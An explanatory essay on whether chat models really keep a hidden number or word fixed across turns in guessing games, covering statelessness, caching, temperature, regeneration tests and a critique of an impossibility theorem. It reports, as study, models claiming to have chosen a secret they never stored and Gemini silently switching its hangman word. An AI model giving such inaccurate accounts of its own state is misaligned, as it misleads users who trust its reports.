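# Testing whether a language model keeps a hidden choice fixed across a conversation

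## The guessing game and what a chat model carries between turns

Twenty Questions is a parlour game in which one player chooses an object and the others try to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The chooser must keep the same object until the end. A large language model (a program trained to predict how a text continues, used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can play the chooser, and its answers usually read like those of someone who has an object in mind. It is harder than it looks to establish whether the model has chosen an object, because it keeps very little from one turn of the conversation to the next.

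Suppose a player asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 100 and keep it secret, and the model replies that it has one. The player asks whether the number is a multiple of 10, and the model says yes. The player then asks whether it is odd, and the model says yes again. Either answer would be fine alone, but no multiple of 10 is odd. The model may have forgotten its number, or it may have lied. It may also never have had a number and only said that it did. The number in this game is the *hidden object*, which is the thing the model claims to have chosen but has not written where the player can read it.

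*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), has rules that account for this failure. The model picks a secret word from a fixed list, and a program playing the user asks whether the word falls under some broader term, as "dog" falls under "animal". The program keeps track of which words still fit all the answers. The rules single out outcomes that a player with a real word could produce only by mistake: no word on the list still fits, or one word is left and the model denies that it is the secret word. The program also asks trap questions. With probability 0.1 it asks about a category that only ruled-out words belong to, so "no" is the only consistent answer, and with the same probability it asks about a category that all the remaining words share.

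Earlier trials mostly did not test whether a model can keep a secret that nobody has typed. In *Chatbots as Problem Solvers*, Noever and McKee (2023) had the December 2022 version of ChatGPT answer questions about six objects, among them an oven, a tiramisu and the letter Q. They report success on all six and credit the chatbot's memory across questions. But by their description, each round came with a new object, so its name was already in the conversation and the model only had to reread it.

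### What happens at each turn

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are often whole short words ("yes", "odd") and otherwise fragments of longer ones. When the player sends a question, the software around the model assembles the *transcript*, which is all the text the model receives at that turn, including its instructions, the earlier messages and its own earlier replies. The model uses this text to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text and the software draws again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

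At the next turn, the model starts over from the transcript, which is now one question and one answer longer. Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* tells developers who build on Claude to send the full conversation history with every request. The company's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, says that the model doesn't remember anything between requests.

So when the player in the example asks whether the number is odd, the model receives the request to think of a number, a reply claiming to have one, the question about multiples of 10, the word "yes", and the new question. This input contains no number and no separate record that a choice took place. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. A developer could type "I have chosen a number" into the history, and the next request would be exactly the same as if the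 model had produced the line.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Chance enters this process in one place, the draw. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much of it there is. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities. Lowering $T$ stretches the gaps between scores, so the likeliest token takes a larger share.

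Suppose that after "Is it odd?" the model can produce only two tokens, "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$, this squares the probabilities to 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At $T = 0.1$, the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.98. At $T = 2$, the two probabilities move closer together, to about 0.55 and 0.45.

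The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so by convention that setting means *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token. Under greedy decoding, the model in this example answers "yes" every time, even though the underlying probabilities are still 60 to 40. The consistent answer doesn't show that the model has settled on an odd number, because "yes" only has to be more likely than any other token to be chosen every time.

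### The activation cache

A secret that doesn't appear in the text could be stored in the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing a transcript. The software keeps some of these numbers.

Most current chat models are transformers, a design in which each token's processing draws on the tokens before it through a step called attention. At each layer the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and for the newest token also a query. It compares the query with all the keys so far to get a set of weights, and uses the weights to mix the values. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) writes the result for token $t$ as

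$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\mathbf{v}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $\alpha_{tj}$ is its weight. Only the newest query appears in this sum, but it needs the keys and values of every earlier token. Computing them all again for each new token would be wasteful, so the software stores them. This store is the key-value cache, or *activation cache*. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) divides the work into two phases: the model first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, which fills the cache, and then adds one new key and value (per layer and attention head) for each token it generates.

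The cache only saves the work of recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens. These do not depend on later tokens, as *Lexico* (2024) notes, so software that discards the cache and runs the transcript through the model again gets the same numbers. Rounding can differ slightly between runs, which matters for exactly repeatable output, but the model can't use these differences to store a hidden choice. *Prompt Cache* (2023) likewise notes that caching does not affect accuracy in any model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones. Commercial services also reuse cached prefixes across separate requests. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* promises the same response with or without the feature, and reuse requires an exact text match. By default, an unused entry expires after five minutes. If a player waits an hour before asking the next question, the service has to process the transcript again,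 but the player is at no disadvantage.

If two guessing games have identical transcripts up to and including the reply "I have a number", the number cannot be 37 in one and 73 in the other, because identical text produces identical activations. Chance enters only when a token is drawn, and every drawn token appears in the text. So when the model says it has a number without writing one down, it has not made a random pick that it could later forget.

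The text itself could still determine the choice. The activations over "I have a number" might represent 37 in every game that opens with those exact words, and attention would make that information available at later tokens. The choice could also depend on which reply is sampled, since the architecture allows "Got one!" and "Okay, ready" to lead to different numbers.

At the next turn, a chat model either repeats the computation it did over its first reply, from the same text, or reads the results from the cache. If it had settled on a tiger during that reply, the tiger is still represented at the next turn, but it may never have settled on one. *The Stateless AI Guessing Game*, a short essay on prompting, puts the problem in a popular but slightly inaccurate way when it compares the game to playing against "an amnesiac" that may settle on a tiger while writing its first reply and then resets.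 Its advice to have the model write the object into the conversation, in a code or a language the player can't read, is still sound.

### What "stateless" means

A system is *stateless*, as the term is used here, if it carries nothing from one turn to the next except the transcript and what can be computed from it. A stateless model can still use a fact that the player typed forty messages ago, as long as the transcript still includes it.

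It is also compatible with a company storing the conversation on its own servers. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, but it also offers developers ways to have the service keep the history. A developer who chains replies this way still pays for all the earlier tokens as input. Anthropic has a similar option in beta, in which later requests send only the new messages. These options change who holds the text, but they don't add a secret number to it.

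A stateless model can still play the game without contradicting itself if it uses any rule that gives it the same number from the opening message at every turn.

Many recent models also write *hidden reasoning*, text the player does not see, before they reply, and a model could state its number there. The number remains available if that text stays in the transcript. But OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example in which the service discards the text between steps, and a number written only there would be lost.

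### Two senses of commitment

To ask whether a model "has committed" to an object is to ask one of two things, and the evidence for them is different.

A model shows *behavioural commitment* at a given point in a conversation if one object fits every answer it has given and every answer it would give to any possible next question. The definition doesn't cover the mechanism that produces those answers. If the transcript so far leaves both 37 and 73 open, the model is behaviourally committed to 37 only if it would say yes to "Is it 37?", no to "Is it 73?", yes to "Is it below 50?", and answer any other question the player might have asked at that moment consistently with 37.

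*Stored commitment* is about mechanism. It requires the model to represent a particular object, either internally or in private notes, and to read it back to produce its answers.

Behavioural commitment and stored commitment don't imply each other. A model might arrive at 7 afresh each time it is asked about its number, and so give perfectly consistent answers without having stored a choice. Such a *fixed favourite* is easy to mistake for a memory. A model might also have 51 written in its notes and still answer that its number is prime, because it fails to notice that 51 is 3 times 17. Asking the model questions tests behavioural commitment, while testing stored commitment requires inspecting or altering its notes or activations.

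### Wheeler's game

A consistent set of answers does not establish even behavioural commitment, as a story from the physicist John Archibald Wheeler shows. In *Law Without Law*, Wheeler (1983) describes playing Twenty Questions after dinner. When his turn came to leave the room, the others kept him out for a suspiciously long time, and everyone was smiling when he came back. He questioned them in turn, and the answers came quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which was odd for a plain yes or no. At last he asked whether the word was "cloud". The answer was yes, and everyone burst out laughing.

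The other players had agreed not to choose a word. Each could answer as he pleased, as long as he had in mind a word that fit his answer and all the earlier ones. This rule caused the delays, because each new answer left fewer words that fit. The questions and answers together produced "cloud". *Do Our Questions Create the World?*, by the journalist John Horgan, quotes Wheeler telling him in 1991 that the word "wasn't in the room when I came in". Wheeler meant the story as an analogy for quantum measurement. He held that an electron has no definite position before the experimenter measures it.

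The story describes a way to play the guessing game well without a hidden object. In this strategy, called *deferred choice*, the answerer settles a fact about the object only when a question requires it. A chat model is in much the same position as Wheeler's friends, since it has the earlier answers but no agreed word. Wheeler's friends checked that some word still fit before each reply, but nothing requires the model to do this. The model that called its number a multiple of 10 and then called it odd either didn't check that some number fit both answers or checked badly.

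If the model had made the check every time, the transcript would look just like one from a player who chose 40 at the start and stuck to it. The two players could still differ in how they would have answered questions nobody asked. Wheeler remarks that other questions would have led him to a different word, whereas if the word had been agreed beforehand, he would have reached the same one whatever he asked. He couldn't rerun the evening to find out, but a researcher can rerun a conversation with a chat model by sending back the same transcript with a different last question.

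## Why answers about one hidden object can disagree

Many chat interfaces let the user discard the model's latest reply and generate another. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use this feature to argue that a chatbot playing Twenty Questions does not choose an object at the start. In their example, a person questions the chatbot, gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. When the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. According to the paper, this could not happen if the chatbot had chosen an object at the start.

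They offer this as an illustration and give no counts from actual games. Their main subject is the character that a chatbot plays, and the hidden object is an analogy for it. They see a chatbot as closer to an improviser than to an actor who has studied a scripted part. At any moment, many characters would fit the conversation so far, and the model's next line makes some of them more likely and rules others out. They call this range of possibilities a "superposition", a word from quantum physics. In Twenty Questions, the superposition includes every object that fits the answers so far, and it shrinks with each new answer.

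Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents any of these objects internally. They also limit their account to *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained to be helpful assistants, and they say it is unclear how that further training affects their account. Commercial chatbots have had this training, so the example is a prediction about them that needs to be tested.

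*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a classroom app in which students ask up to ten questions about a physical object, then go back to any earlier question and ask it again from the same history. In the paper's example game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had already said its object was man-made. When the player asked whether it was relatively small, the model said yes, and the game ended with the guess "lamp". The player then went back and asked the same question 16 times. The model said yes 14 times and no twice. The player continued from one of the "no" answers and learned that the object was not fixed in place, transported people, and had four wheels, and this time the game ended with "car".

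The split over size does not confirm that the model had no fixed object, though Tufino takes it that way. "Relatively small" is vague, and a person thinking of a floor lamp might call it small on one occasion and large on another. The two endings are better evidence, because someone with a lamp in mind would not say that it carries people on four wheels, whatever they had said about its size.

### Why one conversation can't settle the matter

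A commenter on Benzon's essay *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (2023) proposed a simpler version of the game. The player tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, to say only "Ready", and then to answer yes-or-no questions about the number. The commenter thought ChatGPT would not have chosen a number by the time it said "Ready", and expected that different questions from that point could lead to different numbers. Another reader objected that the dispute was unscientific, since neither side could prove its case as long as the answers stayed consistent with each other.

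You can't tell from the finished conversation alone whether a player picked a number at the start or deferred the choice. Suppose the number runs from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the player is asked whether it is greater than 5 and then whether it is even. A player who picks the number first says yes to both if it is 6, 8 or 10, which has probability 0.3. A player who defers the choice says yes to the first question with probability 0.5. That leaves the numbers 6 to 10, three of which are even, so the second yes has probability 3/5, and the probability of both is 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3. The two players also match on the other pairs of answers, with probability 0.2 each for yes-no and no-yes, and 0.3 for no-no.

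The match holds for any list of questions. Let $C_k$ be the set of objects that fit the first $k$ answers, with $C_0$ the full set, and let $p(C_k)$ be the probability that an object drawn at the start falls in $C_k$. A player who defers correctly gives the $k$-th answer with probability $p(C_k)/p(C_{k-1})$. Over $n$ questions these multiply to

$$\frac{p(C_1)}{p(C_0)}\cdot\frac{p(C_2)}{p(C_1)}\cdots\frac{p(C_n)}{p(C_{n-1})}=p(C_n),$$

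because everything cancels except the last numerator and $p(C_0)$, which is 1. And $p(C_n)$ is exactly the probability that an object drawn at the start would produce those answers. It makes no difference if the questioner adapts each question to the answers so far. Playing a thousand fresh games doesn't help either, since both players produce every possible transcript equally often. The discussion of Benzon's essay contains the same argument about text in general: drawing each word according to its probability given the earlier words is equivalent to drawing the whole text at once.

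The questioner can tell the two players apart by returning to a point in the middle of a game. Suppose the questioner asks "Is it greater than 5?" in two branches that start from the same point. If the player fixed a number before the branches split, the answers always agree. If the player samples each answer afresh, both are yes with probability 0.25 and both are no with probability 0.25, so they agree half the time. Ten such branches would all agree only once in 512 tries on average. The dispute about "Ready" is therefore testable, provided that somebody can restore the conversation to the moment after that word.

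When the model strongly favors one answer to a question, it takes more branches to reveal a disagreement. If the model says yes with probability $q$, two branches agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. At the rate in Tufino's game, 14 out of 16, this is about 0.78, so a player who had resampled the answer once would most likely have seen no change.

### Repeatable answers that fit no number

Greedy decoding makes every branch that repeats a question agree, but the answers to different questions may still fit no single object. Imagine a model whose probabilities are exactly right for a number drawn evenly from 1 to 10, and suppose that the software always takes the likelier answer. In three separate branches from the same point, the player asks three different questions:

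- "Is it greater than 4?" Six of the ten numbers are, so the model says yes.
- "Is it less than 7?" Six of the ten numbers are, so the model says yes.
- "Is it 5 or 6?" Only two of the ten numbers qualify, so the model says no.

The model will give these answers every time, and no number fits all three. But if the player asks the same questions in a single conversation, the answers are consistent. Once the model has answered that the number is above 4, only two of the six remaining numbers are below 7, so it answers no to the second question.

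Someone in the discussion of Benzon's essay claimed that at temperature zero the model has chosen a number by the time "Ready" appears. The claim was about a variant in which the model writes both the questions and the answers. It is reasonable for that variant because, with no outside input, the text up to "Ready" determines the rest of the conversation, including the final number. When a person asks the questions, that text determines only how the model would answer each possible question, and those answers may not all fit a single number.

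### Contradictions within a single conversation

A player who defers correctly never contradicts an earlier answer. Real models often do, as the number that was both odd and a multiple of 10 illustrates, although Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as if it deferred correctly. Correct deferral requires the model to put a probability of exactly zero on every answer that no remaining object fits. The model has no list of remaining objects, so at each turn it has to work out from the transcript what the earlier answers exclude. It can get this wrong or leave a little probability on an impossible answer.

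Small error rates add up over a long game. If a model has a 2% chance of giving an impossible answer to each of 20 questions, and the errors are independent, about a third of its games will contain a contradiction ($1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$). A low temperature nearly eliminates errors when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, but makes them nearly certain when it gives the impossible answer a higher probability.

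Contradictions like these are poor evidence about whether the model ever chose an object. A player who has chosen a number can make the same mistakes by misjudging a fact about it. A conversation can also look faultless even though the object changes partway through. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In hangman, a host picks a secret word, shows a blank for each letter and fills in the letters that the player guesses correctly. They played it in November 2025 with Gemini 3, whose interface shows a summary of the model's hidden reasoning. On the first turn, the summary gave the secret word as "GALAXY", and the model displayed six blanks. The player then asked for an A. On the second turn, the summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A.

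A player who read only the replies would have found nothing wrong, since many six-letter words have no A. The summaries may not record everything the model computed, but if they are roughly accurate, the model chose a word, lost it when the service dropped the reasoning, and chose another that fit the six blanks.

### A silent choice depends only on the text

Gemini could pick a word at random because it wrote the word down, even if only in its hidden reasoning. Randomness enters only when the software samples a token, so the text so far must determine any choice a model makes without writing it down.

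In the "Ready" game, the model's reply has only one permitted wording. If the model has chosen a number by then, it must therefore have the same number in every conversation that opens with the same instructions and message. Someone could test this by starting many such conversations and asking for the number straight after "Ready". If the model names different numbers, either it had not chosen one or it doesn't report its choice reliably.

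Different wordings of a freer reply could lead to different numbers, but the wording would have to vary randomly. To make 100 numbers equally likely, the model would need at least 100 distinguishable replies, with as much randomness among them as in six or seven coin flips ($\log_2 100\approx 6.6$). The transcript would then encode the number, and anyone with a copy of the model could decode it by running the text through the model. Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that a chatbot could deliberately record its object, either in encoded form in the visible conversation or in a monologue that the user doesn't see.

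The player's wording can affect the choice too. A model might choose 37 after "Think of a number" and 73 after "Please think of a number". The difference would look random to the player, but sending the first message again would lead to 37 again.

The simplest way for a model to answer from the text alone is to give a fixed favourite, such as the 7 that GPT-4o tends to pick. A model with a favourite can give the same answer to a repeated question in every branch without storing a choice, so identical reveals in the regeneration test don't show that it stored one. Different reveals are strong evidence against a choice made at the start.

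Baldelli and colleagues found that models strongly favoured certain words when revealing their secret in Hangman. "Planet" came up most for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and "python" for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, while two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 leaned towards "elephant" and "apple". They add that greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would produce the same secret every time. Training is one possible cause of these preferences. A commenter on Benzon's essay gives a made-up example in which rewarding good stories raises the chance that a story opens with "Once" from 10% to 90%. The same process could favour a particular number or word.

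Even if a model names "planet" whenever someone asks for its hidden word, it could have answered earlier letter guesses without regard to that word. The model's favourite word can also change as the transcript grows. If it has wrongly told the player that the word contains no P, "planet" no longer fits, and a fresh pick based on the longer transcript should be a different word.

### The impossibility theorem

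Baldelli and colleagues go further and claim a proof that an agent without private memory cannot play such games properly. Their setting is a conversation in rounds. At round $t$ the player sends a message $x_t$ and the agent replies with $y_t$. The public history after that round is

$$H_t=(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_t,y_t).$$

A *public-only agent* is one whose replies depend only on text that the player can also see. Formally, it draws each reply from a distribution $\pi$ that takes nothing else into account:

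$$y_t\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t).$$

In games called *private state interactive tasks*, the agent first chooses a secret $s$ from a set $D$. From then on, a fixed rule $\mathcal{R}$ determines the correct reply $\mathcal{R}(s,H_{t-1},x_t)$. In Hangman, $D$ is a dictionary and the rule gives the positions, if any, of the guessed letter in the secret word.

The theorem states that if $D$ contains at least two secrets, no public-only agent can guarantee both hidden-state consistency and public underdetermination, two properties that a good host should have. *Hidden-state consistency* means that, for some fixed secret $s$ in $D$, every reply is the one that the rule prescribes for $s$. *Public underdetermination* means that, until the rules of the game have singled out the secret, the public history is also compatible with at least one other secret. A host who reveals the word on the first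 turn violates public underdetermination.

The proof starts from a point where at least two secrets fit the history. The player then sends a message $x_t$ that separates two of these secrets, $s$ and $s'$, meaning that the rule prescribes one reply, $r$, for $s$ and a different one, $r'$, for $s'$. Consistency requires the agent to always give the reply prescribed for the true secret. The history and message are the same in both cases, so the agent draws its reply from the same distribution. One distribution cannot put all its probability on two different replies, so consistency fails for at least one of the secrets. Randomising doesn't help, because an agent that answers yes or no with equal probability is wrong half the time whichever secret is true.

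They apply the result to reasoning models whose hidden text the service discards after each turn. Such a model can write a word in its reasoning, as Gemini did, but it is a public-only agent again at the next turn.

### An agent that always plays "jazz"

A simple agent seems to do what the theorem rules out. It plays every game of Hangman as though its word were "jazz", one of the words that Baldelli and colleagues mention as a possible pick. The agent keeps no notes, because the word is built into the way it responds. Each reply depends only on the guesses in the public text, so it is a public-only agent. This objection is original to this analysis.

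Suppose the agent has chosen the word "jazz" and the player guesses E, A and N. The agent says there is no E, puts an A in the second of four blanks, and says there is no N. Every reply is correct for "jazz", which gives hidden-state consistency. The words "walk" and "salt" fit the replies equally well, which gives public underdetermination. The agent says yes if the player asks in one branch whether the word is "jazz", and no if the player asks in another whether it is "walk". Answers will differ like this between branches in every game until the guesses have ruled out every other word.

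For an agent that always plays "jazz", the proof fails at the step that assumes $s'$ is the true secret. The definition of consistency requires the replies to match *some* fixed secret, while the proof requires them to match *whichever* secret is the true one, out of all those that still fit the history. This agent only has to meet the definition's requirement, because its true word is never "walk".

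Wheeler's friends are also a problem for the definitions. In any one game, their answers all fit a single word, such as "cloud", and for most of the game they fit other words too. So the friends satisfy both conditions as written, unless consistency also requires the word to be the same in every branch from a given point. The "jazz" agent satisfies even that stricter requirement.

Baldelli and colleagues could reply that an agent with only one possible word doesn't *choose* a secret, as their task requires. The wording of their proof gives this some support, since they conclude that consistency must fail "for some secret". On that reading, a proper host must be able to play correctly with any word in the dictionary while the public text leaves the word open, and the theorem is true. But it then no longer supports the broader claim that a model needs private memory to answer consistently about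 a hidden word, because the "jazz" agent does so without any. Whether existing chat models behave like that agent has to be tested, and in the Hangman experiments by Baldelli and colleagues they mostly did not.

### What the proof does establish

The argument can be repaired by letting the secret vary. Call it $S$, and suppose that, given the public history, $s$ and $s'$ both have some probability of being its value. A public-only agent's reply depends on the history and the new message alone, so the secret makes no difference to it:

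$$P(y_t\mid H_{t-1},x_t,S=s)=P(y_t\mid H_{t-1},x_t,S=s').$$

If the correct reply to the message differs between the two cases, the agent must sometimes give the wrong one. So a public-only agent cannot hold a secret that could have been different given the same transcript.

Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10 at random, seals it in an envelope and has the model answer questions about it. When asked whether the number is greater than 5, the model will be right half the time, whatever strategy it uses. For a question whose correct answer is yes with probability $q$, its best possible success rate is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. A chatbot that claims to have silently drawn a random number is also guessing when it answers questions about that number, but in its case no number has been recorded anywhere.

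A public-only agent can still have the kind of secret the "jazz" agent has, which the transcript determines but the player has not worked out. Such secrets are easy to expose. A player who can rerun the agent can send back the transcript with a request to reveal the word, read the answer, and return to the game. A player who cannot rerun the agent but has finished one game against the "jazz" agent will win the next one on the first guess.

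Private notes remove the restriction because they can differ between two games with the same public text. The host's notes could contain "jazz" in one game and "walk" in the other, and the player couldn't tell which game it was until they made a guess whose answer differed for the two words.

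## Setting up the game and choosing the decoding

Before the first message, a tester has to decide what the model may choose from, who writes its claim to have chosen, what answers it may give, whether it may reason in private, and how random the sampling should be. All of these decisions affect what a contradiction shows.

### What the model may choose from

A range of whole numbers is the easiest domain to score because you can check whether an answer fits with arithmetic. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the instruction "Think of an integer between 1 and n, but don't say it to me", with ranges of 2 to 40 numbers. They ask about each number in 200 separate conversations, so larger ranges need more requests. The numbers 1 to 10 take 2,000 requests per model, and 1 to 100 would take 20,000.

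In a small range, a model with no stored number will often name the same number twice by luck. If it picks evenly and afresh in each of two branches, the picks match with probability $1/n$ for a range of $n$ numbers, which is 1/2 for two numbers and 1/100 for a hundred. Real models don't pick evenly. If a model names number $i$ with probability $p_i$, two fresh picks match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, so a model that names 47 half the time gives matching picks at least a quarter of the time, even in a range of 1 to 100. The experiment in Gramener's *We asked LLMs to pick a random number* found favourites in all three models it covered, namely 47, 42 and 72.

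When the questions differ from branch to branch, a large range makes it easier for random answers to fit some number. Seven yes-or-no questions have $2^7 = 128$ possible patterns of answers. If the questions are well chosen, 100 of those patterns fit a number from 1 to 100, so a model that flips a coin for each answer looks consistent 78% of the time. With ten numbers, at most 10 of the 128 patterns fit, or 8%. A tester who wants the larger range needs more questions. With twenty questions, coin flips fit some number from 1 to 100 less than once in 10,000 tries.

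A closed list of objects makes the game more natural, but someone has to decide the facts about them in advance. Huang and colleagues also run a game with 60 objects and a table that ranks them by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The volume ranking runs from a coffee bean to the Great Pyramid of Giza. Such rankings can still be disputed. The table places plastic above water in density, although polyethylene floats. The model also needs to see the list, because otherwise it might choose an object that isn't on it. A cat and a bicycle are neighbours in the weight ranking, and a model that had chosen a car tyre, which is not listed, could truthfully answer that its object is heavier than the cat and lighter than the bicycle. A scorer who considers only the listed objects would count that as a contradiction.

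Letting the model choose any object leads to more disputes about facts, as Tufino's "relatively small" lamp showed. In *I asked two ‘smart’ LLMs to play 20 Questions with each other*, Minton (2026) copied messages between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered, and Claude Opus 4.7, which asked. Gemini told him at the start that its object was a lighthouse, and Claude guessed it on question 18. Gemini denied that the object's primary purpose had to do with housing people, although keepers used to live in many lighthouses. It also grouped the object with buildings such as stations and terminals. These answers are defensible, but a scorer who didn't know the object could have argued for the opposite ones. Because the word "lighthouse" was in Gemini's own conversation, the game tested only whether the model could stick to a word it could reread.

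A secret word, as in hangman, avoids most of these disputes because words have standard spellings and a program can search a dictionary for those that still fit. But models read text in tokens, which usually span several letters, so a model may have a definite word and still misjudge whether it contains an R.

A medical condition is closer to practical use, such as a chatbot that plays a patient for students, but it is the hardest domain to score. Influenza often but not always causes a cough, so the model can answer "yes" or "no" to a question about coughing without contradicting that choice, and even a long interview may not rule out any condition. A tester who chooses this domain needs a case sheet that fixes the findings for each condition, which means using a closed list again.

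The numbers 1 to 100 are a very good choice for a first test. A closed list, such as a list of animals, is a useful second domain because a model may pick one number unusually often without doing the same for any animal.

### Who writes "I have chosen one"

Huang and colleagues place the same acknowledgement after the instruction in every trial: "Got it! I've thought of an integer between 1 and n. What's next?" An experimenter could instead let the model write this line.

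A model that always settles on 37 after those words can do so no matter who wrote them. But when the line is supplied, the model generates no tokens before the first question, so it can't use them to make a choice. It can't write a number in hidden reasoning, encode a random pick in the wording of the line, or reply that it is unable to keep a secret.

If the tester scripts the line in which the model says it has chosen, every branch starts from the same words, in every run and for every model. But the claim then comes from the tester rather than the model, so it is weak support for the connection Huang and colleagues draw between their results and "false promises" by language models.

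A middle course is to have the model write the line once, then save that text and send it back in every branch. The claim is then the model's own, and every branch still starts from the same text. Repeating the test with about ten separately generated lines will show whether the outcome depends on the wording of one of them.

Some services restrict what a tester can change in the conversation history. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for developers who use that model through Amazon's cloud, the service ties each block of hidden reasoning to the conversation before it, so a request that alters those earlier turns returns an error. A tester can still branch the conversation after such a block.

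### Which answers to permit

Most tests require the model to answer only "yes" or "no". A program can score these replies without interpreting them, and the whole answer is usually a single token, which matters for the methods described below. The restriction also forces the model to choose one even where an honest player would hesitate.

In Minton's game, Gemini could also answer "sometimes" or "I don't know", though it never did. These options prevent some false contradictions, but an evasive model can use them to avoid committing to one object, because "sometimes" rules out almost no objects. They make sense for freely chosen objects and medical conditions, but not for numbers from 1 to 100, since each number is either odd or even.

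Unrestricted replies can contain information that a one-word answer leaves out. When a player in a hangman game from Baldelli and colleagues brought up the secret word, Gemini 3 replied that it was not written anywhere in the conversation. It offered to continue with a word such as "RHYTHM" or "SYSTEM", both of which fit the six blanks and contain no A. The reply is right about the transcript, but a model can produce such a sentence from text about chatbots in its training data, so it is poor evidence of what happened inside the model. A practical compromise is to require "yes" or "no" throughout the game and ask an open question only at the end of a branch.

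Some replies will break the rule, whatever it is. The tester should decide beforehand how to count refusals, because a model that refuses to answer the hard questions looks more consistent than one that attempts them.

### Hidden reasoning off, on or kept

A test of whether a model can hold an object without writing it down should be run with hidden reasoning off. If reasoning is on and kept between turns, the model may be consistent only because it can read the object in its earlier reasoning.

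Reasoning defaults differ between models and change over time. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that a request with no reasoning setting runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. A tester who changes only the model's name in a script would therefore be comparing a game played without reasoning to one played with it. Developers can turn reasoning off on Opus 5, but only at an effort level of "high" or below. When it is on, the reasoning arrives as an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary, so it is easy to overlook. According to AWS, developers cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.1.

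OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as models that can run with no reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that can't. GPT-5.6 makes reasoning from all earlier turns available by default, whereas earlier models drop it after the current turn. A field in the response shows which applied. A tester who manages the history by hand must send back every item the model returned, including the encrypted reasoning, or the reasoning is lost regardless of the setting.

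### What a low temperature buys and costs

At temperature 0, the same text should always produce the same reply. If the player asks "Is it above 50?" in one branch and "Is it 50 or below?" in another, otherwise identical branch, and the model says yes to both, the tester can't attribute the contradiction to random sampling. In principle, one request per question is also enough to map how the model would answer everything a player could ask at that point.

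The drawback of greedy decoding is that repeating a question provides no new information. All 16 answers in Tufino's game would have been the same, with or without a hidden object. The questions in the branches must therefore differ and be logically related, so that some combinations of answers fit no object.

Greedy decoding also hides how strongly the model favours an answer. *GYROval (2026)*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's warning that measuring at temperature 0 can bias an estimate and make it less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. In the guessing game, the same rounding can turn a coherent set of probabilities into answers that fit no number, as in the example of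 the number that was above 4, below 7 and neither 5 nor 6.

Temperature 0 is also not the setting that most users encounter. Anthropic's software for developers, for example, defaults to 1.0. A contradiction at temperature 0 comes from the model's most likely answers, and a user at the default setting will sometimes get other answers. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o at several temperatures and reached the same conclusion at each.

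### Why temperature 0 still varies

The same input does not always produce the same reply, even at temperature 0. Anthropic warns that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

Part of the cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

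Rounding gives the same total every time if the order of addition never changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the variation in language models to changes in the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the tester can neither see nor control. The paper disputes the popular explanation that results vary because the many processing units in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating one matrix multiplication on the same chip a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

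These differences are tiny, so under greedy decoding they can change which token is chosen only when the top two have almost the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes the same mechanism.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies shared the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once two replies differ by a token, the model is continuing different texts, so the replies diverge further.

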